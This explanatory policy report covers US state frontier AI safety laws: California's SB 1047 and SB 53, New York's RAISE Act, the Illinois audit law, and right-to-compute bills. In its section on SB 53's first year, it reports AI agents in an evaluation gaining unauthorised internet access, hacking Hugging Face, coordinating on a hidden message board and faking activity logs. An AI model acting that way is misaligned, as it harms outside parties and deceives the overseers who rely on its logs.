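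How much each side spent is hard to determine because California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on without dividing its spending among them. Philanthropic grants are easier to trace. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the Center for AI Safety about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave it $6.5 million before the exchange collapsed. These grants went to the research charity rather than the Action Fund, which did the lobbying, but they helped build the organisation whose expertise the Action Fund used. Encode has received money from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder.

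The opponents had far greater resources. Google and Meta are among the richest companies in the world, and Andreessen Horowitz manages tens of billions of dollars. Some opponents also had long-standing ties to the governor. The investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall in 2021.

Both sides have since begun spending on elections. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in 2026. Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars supporting him, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

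### Checking the claims against the text

Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned in a June 2024 letter that developers could go to jail under SB 1047 for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. This was misleading. The bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so a developer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed a crime. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, which made the claim false by the time the bill reached Newsom.

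Li argued in an op-ed that the bill would "shackle open-source development", because nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. In the final text, a "full shutdown" covers only training and the copies the developer controls. If a university had downloaded a model published by Meta, Meta would have had no duty to shut down the university's copy. The objection had more force against earlier drafts, which were less clear on this point.

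The bill would still have made open release riskier for the largest developers. A company would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model did not cause critical harm, even though it cannot recall copies of a model it has published. A cautious company might have kept its biggest models private. The scope of the duty of care is unclear because of an apparent drafting error. The clause on fine-tuned copies appears to cover only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although the amendment was supposed to keep the original developer responsible for those that cost less.

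Opponents also predicted that start-ups would leave the state. Few start-ups could have met the $100 million cost threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing-power threshold, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold, which was set in the statute. Leaving California would not obviously have helped a company that met the test, since the bill's definition of a developer did not mention where the company was based. Start-ups might have been harmed indirectly if large developers had released fewer open models for them to build on.

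Supporters of SB 1047 overstated their case too. Wiener said the bill only asked large developers to do the safety testing they had already promised. But the developers had not agreed to yearly outside audits under state rules, a legal ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, or penalties that could run to tens of millions of dollars. Supporters also called the bill "light-touch", which is a fair description of the testing rules, since developers could choose their own tests, but a less fair one of the liability.

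### The polls

Pollsters got very different answers depending on how they described the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, commissioned a question that told people the bill would create a new regulatory agency, could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might drive companies out of the state. Of those asked, 28 percent were in favour and 46 percent were against. A poll for the Center for AI Safety asked about requiring companies to test their models for safety risks, and 77 percent were in favour.

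Supporters then agreed a neutral wording with someone from the other side, and with that version 62 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. This is the best of the three measures, and it suggests that the Chamber's wording distorted its result more than the Center's did. Support was 34 points lower than the neutral figure in the Chamber's poll and 15 points higher in the Center's. The Chamber's question was also wrong about the large fines, which were a share of the cost of training a covered model, so a small start-up was very unlikely to owe one. Most respondents had probably not thought about the bill before, which would help to explain why the wording mattered so much.

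### The veto

Both chambers passed SB 1047 by about three to one, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He gave three main reasons in his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) quotes at length. He argued that the bill might create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it rested on too little evidence about where the technology was heading.

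Newsom rejected the opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that a state should not regulate national security risks. Astral Codex Ten accused him of inventing a position nobody held, because the bill's critics had spent months demanding that it leave small models alone. That accusation is overstated, since Zoe Lofgren, one of the eight members of Congress, had wanted lawmakers to concentrate on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. But regulating how AI is used does little about the danger that concerned Wiener, because a terrorist who fine-tunes a model will not comply with California's rules. The serious incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the kind of developers that SB 1047 covered.

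Donors may also have influenced the decision. Conway's earlier help shows that opponents had access to the governor, but nobody has shown that access changed his mind.

After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, suggested breaking it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules. SB 53 included the last two.

### The working group and SB 53

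Newsom asked a group of experts to propose something better. Its leaders were Li, who had written the best-known op-ed against the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group nonetheless supported regulation in its June 2025 report. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and recommended that developers disclose their risks, report serious incidents and allow independent evaluation.

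Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, and on July 9, 2025, he added transparency rules based on the report (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Encode and Economic Security Project Action's California branch were sponsors again, with the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group, as the new third sponsor. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three larger business groups said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it.

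According to a legislative committee's analysis, SB 53 was amended to address opponents' concerns. The amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and barred cities from regulating the same risks. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

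The table compares the final texts. The right-hand column follows GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law as signed.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; stricter duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
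| Safety plan | Published protocol, specific enough for an outsider to check compliance | Published framework, which the company must follow |
| Limit on release | No release at unreasonable risk | None |
| Shutdown | Ability required before training | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the company discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
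| Models used only inside the company | Same duties as for release | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, safety advisers, officers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

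SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in that it has no minimum training cost, so it will cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. However, its penalty clause covers only "large" frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold. Smaller developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the clause sets no fine if they don't.

The most important difference between the bills is the standard of conduct. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough. Under SB 53, the company writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for departing from that framework or lying about it. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to be penalised than one with a strict framework, though it would have to publish the framework for critics to read.

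*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had also narrowed who qualified for SB 53's whistleblower protections. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower statute still protects everyone else who reports a breach of the law. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law would have had protection under SB 1047 and may have none now.

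### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and faced a serious test that summer, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had gained unauthorised internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research non-profit METR, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board, around 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their activity logs.

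At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, in the form of death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fake activity logs look like such deception, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. The state's reading therefore probably depends on the requirement of higher catastrophic risk, which the law does not explain.

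Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right. The bill would have required a report whenever a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of its controls, "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one company did not make mass casualties any more likely.

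A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. It would have required safety plans only one year earlier than SB 53, since it would have taken effect in January 2025. The gain would have been longer for audits, which California still does not require. Without that requirement, companies decide what outsiders can see. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of the agents' activity, and they agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate.

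It is also hard to tell whether companies obey SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first account of the incidents from January 2027, with the companies' names removed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to other organizations in this small field. One joined the state's emergency office, two joined Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Cuéllar went to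 Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, went to OpenAI.

The hack changed several positions. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight members of Congress, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. By then New York and Illinois had passed similar laws.

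On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up proposals, due on November 16, on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Two new laws deal with auditors, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that Senate Bill 813 creates state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire, while Assembly Bill 1405 makes AI auditors register from 2029.

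Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On November 16 he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 sets no minimum level of safeguards, so a claim under it would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework, failed to publish or report something the law requires, or misled the public about its risks.

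## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law in California. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December on condition that legislators replace most of it with California's text. In July 2026 Illinois adopted much the same law and added the yearly outside audit that California's legislature had cut from SB 53.

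### The bill New York passed

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, an unofficial reference page.

The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to write and publish a safety protocol, keep detailed records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the rule at the centre of SB 1047. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the bill defined this harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1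 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's model.

The bill also covered some models made by *knowledge distillation*, or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller model can be nearly as capable at a fraction of the cost. Without this clause, a company could have trained a very large model, kept it private and released a distilled copy that fell below the threshold.

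### The AI Alliance's advertisements

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide, and technology companies lobbied her for changes. As part of that campaign, the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded in 2023 to promote open AI development, ran ads against the bill. In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, a report for The Verge, Field (2025) used Meta's public ad library to estimate that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the ads in a month. The ads may have reached more than two million people.

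That is about a cent per person, and "reach" includes everyone who scrolled past. Coppock and colleagues estimated from their experiments that changing one mind with an op-ed costs 50 cents or more, and their participants had read a whole article. The ads are therefore unlikely to have moved public opinion much.

The ads attracted attention mainly because the Alliance's members include universities such as Cornell, New York University, Dartmouth and Notre Dame. The bill exempted universities doing academic research, so it did not threaten them directly. They may still have had reason to worry, because many academics work with models that companies publish openly, and a company might have stopped publishing them if it feared liability for what others did with the copies. The universities' membership lent academic names to a campaign that served the Alliance's corporate members, but it doesn't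 show that anyone at the universities approved the ads or even knew about them.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors often sign a bill they dislike after legislators promise to change it in the next session through a *chapter amendment*. The RAISE Act's amendment replaced nearly everything in the bill. Axios reported on December 11 that Hochul's draft crossed out the act and substituted text almost identical to SB 53. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws the same day.

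Legislators at first refused such a weak version, and for a while neither side would compromise, but legislative leaders eventually won some additions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, and legislators agreed to make her changes the following year, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025).

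The amendment, which the New York State Senate has published, replaces the whole article that the 2025 act created. The new statement of intent, on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, repeats a sentence in California's SB 53 nearly word for word. SB 53 also provides that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, and the New York article has a section headed "Loss of equity". The software that reporters used in 2019 to find copied bills would easily have caught this. But here the model was another state's statute, and a governor's office brought it to New York without needing a think tank or membership body to circulate it.

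| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute | As in California, with the main duties on developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Limit on release | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safety plan | Published protocol | Published framework, as in California |
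| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Adds a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 |

New York kept its faster deadline for incident reports, while California normally allows 15 days. The new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, may prove more important. Developers will have to register and pay a fee towards it, according to Bloomberg Government. The amended act also has a section on rulemaking, so the state can add details without a new statute. In California, incident reports go to an emergency-services agency that does not specialise in AI. A regulator with its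 own income and staff makes it more feasible for the state to enforce a law.

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example of the loss. In the original New York bill, a reportable incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The bill would have taken effect in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to decide whether the attack met that test. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline but uses nearly the same definitions as California, whose officials decided that the attack did not have to be reported.

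Field's headline called the law "defanged", while the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large technology companies, celebrated a win over "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs". Both descriptions fit, because the bill had lost its main duty by agreement before Hochul signed it, but she could have vetoed it and left New York with nothing. The 2025 text was still less durable than Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which stayed on the books for two years before legislators replaced it.

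### The super PACs

In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future named Bores, who was running for a US House seat in Manhattan, as its first target. Hochul had not yet decided on his bill. A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped launch this one. It argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would produce a patchwork of rules and hold back American AI.

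Some of its ads also attacked Bores on issues that had little to do with AI safety, such as his past work at Palantir, a data company whose software the federal immigration agency uses. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future. By February 2026 the committee had spent more than $1 million against Bores. A super PAC linked to Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, had spent about $450,000 supporting him.

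Spending on this scale can affect a House primary, where few people vote. Other state legislators may also take it as a warning that sponsoring a frontier AI bill could bring a seven-figure campaign against them if they seek higher office. It does not seem to have deterred legislators in Illinois. Six months after Leading the Future singled out Bores, the Illinois House passed a stricter bill than the one Hochul had accepted, with no votes against.

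### Illinois adds an audit

Six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly ignoring it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, both Democrats from the Chicago suburbs, sponsored Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it, the Daily Herald reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

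Most of the act follows the California and New York laws, but it adds a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires this. The act also strengthens the rules on reporting concerns inside the company. Davis Wright Tremaine lists a ban on local AI regulation among the act's distinctive features, although SB 53 already bars California's cities from regulating the same risks.

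| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main addition to the shared text | Protection for whistleblowers on safety teams | 72-hour reports; a dedicated office | The audit; stronger internal reporting |

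The audit addresses a weakness in California's approach, which has no routine way to find out whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, which makes a company disclose the facts but does not judge whether its shares are a good investment. Auditors check the disclosures.

Such an audit checks whether a company does what it promised in its framework, but the company chooses the standard. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above 50. An auditor could catch the company if it skipped the test or released a model that scored 60. But if the company had set the limit at 80, the auditor would have to approve the release of the same model.

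TechNet, the trade association that had preferred transparency rules to mandates in Colorado, objected to the audit for a different reason. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to Capitol News Illinois. The objection is reasonable. Supporters such as the Transparency Coalition compare AI auditors to accounting firms, but AI auditing does not yet have anything like the detailed standards that accountants developed over decades, or the federal board that has supervised the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Illinois requires companies to hire auditors from a profession that barely exists. California's Senate Bill 813 creates state-approved auditors but does not require companies to hire them. The 2028 start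 date gives the two states time to combine state approval of auditors with mandatory audits.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while other technology companies lobbied hard against it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The report attributes the loss of an audit requirement from New York's bill to heavy industry influence. Anthropic had already backed SB 53. OpenAI had opposed it and had earlier favoured protecting developers from liability, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI now describes the three laws as "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress can later adopt, MultiState reported. An op-ed in the Daily Herald used the same phrase to praise the Illinois law. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign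 against Bores, who had written a bill with the same purpose.

OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to change its position. Once two large states had nearly identical laws, a third cost the company very little and made it less likely that Illinois would write something quite different. An audit is a small expense for a company of its size. OpenAI may also have changed its view of the risks, since it later asked California to strengthen SB 53, which its own convenience did not require.

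### Free-market institutes disagree

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, published John Bailey's comparison of the three laws in October 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This position is notable for a free-market institute, given R Street's opposition to SB 1047 and Colorado's law.

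Bailey's argument also fits free-market principles. A disclosure rule lets companies choose their own methods and lets customers, investors and insurers judge the result. Such a rule suits economists who believe that markets work well when buyers have information. Bailey's argument would not justify a ban on releasing risky models, so the endorsement covers the laws that states enacted but not the original bills.

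Howell (2026), also at AEI, argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that frontier developers can't do it alone. Will Rinehart, another AEI fellow, told Reason that any comprehensive California law would probably become the national standard because so many AI companies are based there. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, compared state laws to laboratory experiments, saying that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment."

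R Street took a harder line, including the RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten" list of the worst state policies. Its *AI Policy Contagion* likens the spread of frontier mandates to a disease. The two institutes share most of their principles and disagree largely about whether disclosure rules will lead to licensing. Disclosure is a low-burden way to learn about a dangerous technology if states stop there, but an institute that opposes licensing has reason to resist disclosure from the start if it expects licensing to follow.

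### One standard, and who set it

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues, at the firm Skadden, wrote that Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine saw "a de facto national compliance standard". John Dearie of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, whose corporate advisers include Meta and Amazon, complained of an "uncoordinated" state approach in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* described the three laws as looking intentionally coordinated. The laws' shared wording supports the views of Davis Wright Tremaine and the GW center, although Hochul's decision to copy SB 53 explains most of that wording without any joint plan.

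A developer sells the same frontier model nationwide, so it has to meet the strictest version of each duty. In practice, New York will require it to report within 72 hours, California will require this within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and Illinois will require an audit. Each state can therefore raise the national standard on one point without the others' agreement. A ride-hailing company, by contrast, could offer one service in Austin and another in Houston.

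Andreessen Horowitz thinks the Constitution forbids this kind of state law. The clause that lets Congress regulate interstate commerce also stops states from burdening that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025), written for the firm, argued that the California and New York proposals imposed costs far beyond those states that outweighed the benefits within them. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pig-housing rule even though farmers in other states supplied nearly all the pork. The firm also made its argument before Hochul rewrote the New York bill. Publishing a safety plan costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a plan written for California will serve in New York with few changes.

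The more serious criticism, made in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, is that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the texts of the laws support this point. Legislators in both California and New York passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban survived the governor. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, finds more broadly that stricter state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

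"Lowest common denominator" accurately describes how states chose the shared text, which contains roughly what the leading companies would accept. But a legal duty to keep a promise is better than the promise alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation also found that each of the three leading developers had retreated from its safety commitments, or worked around them, in the previous two years. Under SB 53 a developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The laws make such retreats public, which may deter some companies and will at least show legislators where a stricter rule is needed.

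The standard has also risen since California set it. Illinois restored the audit requirement less than a year after California dropped it, and a White House task force has since given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), from the same newsletter, reports that California published proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. If California enacts them, companies that praised the states for agreeing with each other will have to decide whether they still want New York and Illinois to follow California.

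## Right-to-compute laws

Opponents of Colorado's law and of the frontier AI laws mostly fought them one bill at a time. Since 2025, several free-market institutes have also promoted *right-to-compute laws* as a more general defence. These laws treat owning and using computing power as a protected right, which government may restrict only for very strong reasons. Montana enacted the first in April 2025. Legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia have proposed their own versions, but none appears to have become law.

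### Computers and printing presses

Supporters compare the right to compute to freedom of the press. Keith Ammon, the Republican behind New Hampshire's proposals, told a meeting that printers once had to register their presses with the king, and that the founders responded by protecting the press in the First Amendment, according to NH Journal's *AI Freedom vs Government Control*. He likened that rule to a federal requirement to register AI models. A state statute could not stop such a requirement, and Ammon's bill disclaims any effect on federal law.

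The advocacy site Right to Compute offers the most absolute version, a model act that derives the right from freedom of thought. It provides that "No law shall limit a person's computing power or access" and makes no exception for fraud or public safety. The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) is milder. It bases the right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression, and lets government restrict computing if the restriction passes a demanding test. The act defines computational resources so broadly, from sensors and software to "analog" tools, that almost any rule on technology could raise the question of whether it restricts the right.

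### What a court would ask

A company that challenges an economic regulation normally has to show that the rule has no rational connection to a legitimate aim. Montana's act reverses this by requiring restrictions on the private, lawful use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest to meet of the three tests that courts apply to laws on speech.

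If Montana required any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours, a developer might sue to block the rule under the state's Right to Compute Act. The court would first decide whether the rule restricts computing at all. The state would argue that a company that files its reports can still train and sell whatever model it likes. The developer would reply that the act covers conditions, and that fines make the reports a condition of doing business. The state's best chance may be to win on this question, because the rest of the test applies only to restrictions. The act also refers to restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If a court made the developer prove such an infringement first, the act would add little to existing constitutional protections.

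If the rule is a restriction, the state needs a compelling interest, which the act defines as one "of the highest order". The act's four examples are risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, deception and fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres. The list omits catastrophic misuse of AI but is not exhaustive, and preventing mass deaths would surely qualify.

Necessity is harder to prove because the catastrophe has not happened. In *Brown*, the 2011 case on violent video games, the Supreme Court held that a state facing strict scrutiny bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence of harm is not enough. Montana would have had much less evidence before July 2026, but it could now point to the Hugging Face break-in and argue that it cannot learn how common such incidents are unless companies report them.

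Finally, the reporting rule must be narrow. The state would have to explain why voluntary reports, or lawsuits after the harm, would not work as well. A duty on the few companies with the largest models is easier to defend than one on every business that uses AI. The rule would therefore probably survive, though only after a lawsuit. A rule requiring developers to get a licence before training would be harder to defend, because it clearly restricts computing and the state would have to explain why reports were not enough.

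### From Montana to ALEC

According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board. The Senate passed the bill 50 to 0. The House passed it 61 to 38, with only three Democrats in favour (Olness and Dietrich, 2025, *2025 Capitol Tracker*).

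Legislators weakened the one duty that the bill placed on companies. The bill's original title referred to "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure that AI controls. The enacted version requires only a risk management policy, which the operator may write after deploying the system, and sets no penalty for failing to write one. The duty applies to AI that plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision". The act does not define this phrase, which comes from the bills on algorithmic discrimination, so it is unclear whether opening a dam's floodgates would count.

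Some supporters missed the change. *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* (Boeh, 2025), an article for South Carolina's Palmetto Promise Institute, lists human override mechanisms and yearly reviews among the law's key provisions, but the enacted law contains neither.

ALEC's model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, came after Montana's law. Morabito (2026) acknowledges in ALEC's guide for legislators, *State AI Policy Toolkit*, that Montana's act "helped inspire" the model. The model repeats the Montana text almost word for word, including references to "sections 1 through 7" that fit Montana's numbering better than its own, but it leaves out the section that requires a risk management policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who has argued for the general idea for 34 years, said he was not involved in writing the original bill, according to the institute's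 *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

An omission in ALEC's model and an error in Montana's act help to show which text the later bills copied. Montana's act tells operators to consider an international standard that it calls "ISO/IEC 4200", but the real number is 42001. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 4657* (2025) and the Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392* repeat the error. ALEC's model omits the section containing the standard, so the two bills almost certainly took at least that section from Montana. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) has the right number. Only New Hampshire's bill, reproduced in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), omits the section as ALEC did.

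| Text | Wording of the test | Risk policy section | Covers the legislature's own laws | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, SB 212 | "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" | Yes | Yes | Law since April 2025 |
| ALEC model | Same | No | Yes | Adopted by autumn 2025 |
| Ohio, HB 392 | "narrowly tailored to achieve" | Yes | No | Out of committee, June 2026 |
| South Carolina, H. 4657 | Same as Montana | Yes | Yes | In committee since January 2026 |
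| New Hampshire, HB 1124 | Same as Montana | No | Yes | Passed the House; Senate sent it to interim study, May 2026 |
| Virginia, HB 1521 | "narrowly tailored to serve", by the "least restrictive means" | Yes, with yearly statements to the state | Yes | Postponed, February 2026 |

In *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state limits on city powers, counted five right-to-compute proposals and traced most of them to ALEC's model bill. Shared wording supports that link for only one proposal. ALEC may still have helped find sponsors for the others, but comparing the texts cannot show whether it did.

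New Hampshire came closest to becoming the second state with a right-to-compute law. A House committee backed the bill 15 to 0, and in March 2026 the House passed it by voice vote on its consent calendar, a list of bills that members do not expect to debate. The House rejected proposals for safeguards on data centres and AI at about the same time, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. Of those who submitted testimony, 96 opposed the bill and 11 supported it, according to *HB1124* (2026), a page kept by the state advocacy group Cornerstone. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) shows that the Senate then sent the bill to interim study, which ended its chances for the session.

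A Virginia committee postponed the state's right-to-compute bill, HB 1521, ten days after its sponsor offered it (LegiScan, *VA HB1521*, 2026). The delay is weak evidence of opposition, since legislators also put off Michelle Maldonado's AI bill on child safety until 2027 (WHRO, 2026). The printed text of HB 1521 carries a notice that the legislature's drafting office did not prepare it, and its drafter is unknown.

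### The rest of ALEC's toolkit

ALEC released its AI toolkit on March 2, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit contains six model policies besides the Right to Compute Act.

| Model policy | What it does | State example in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act | Bans taxes that single out AI | New York's 2023 "robot tax" bill, as a warning |
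| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | Confirms that illegal discrimination stays illegal when someone uses AI | A 2025 Colorado bill |
| Two acts on deepfakes | Extend laws on child abuse images and intimate images to AI-made ones | Virginia laws of 2019 and 2024 |
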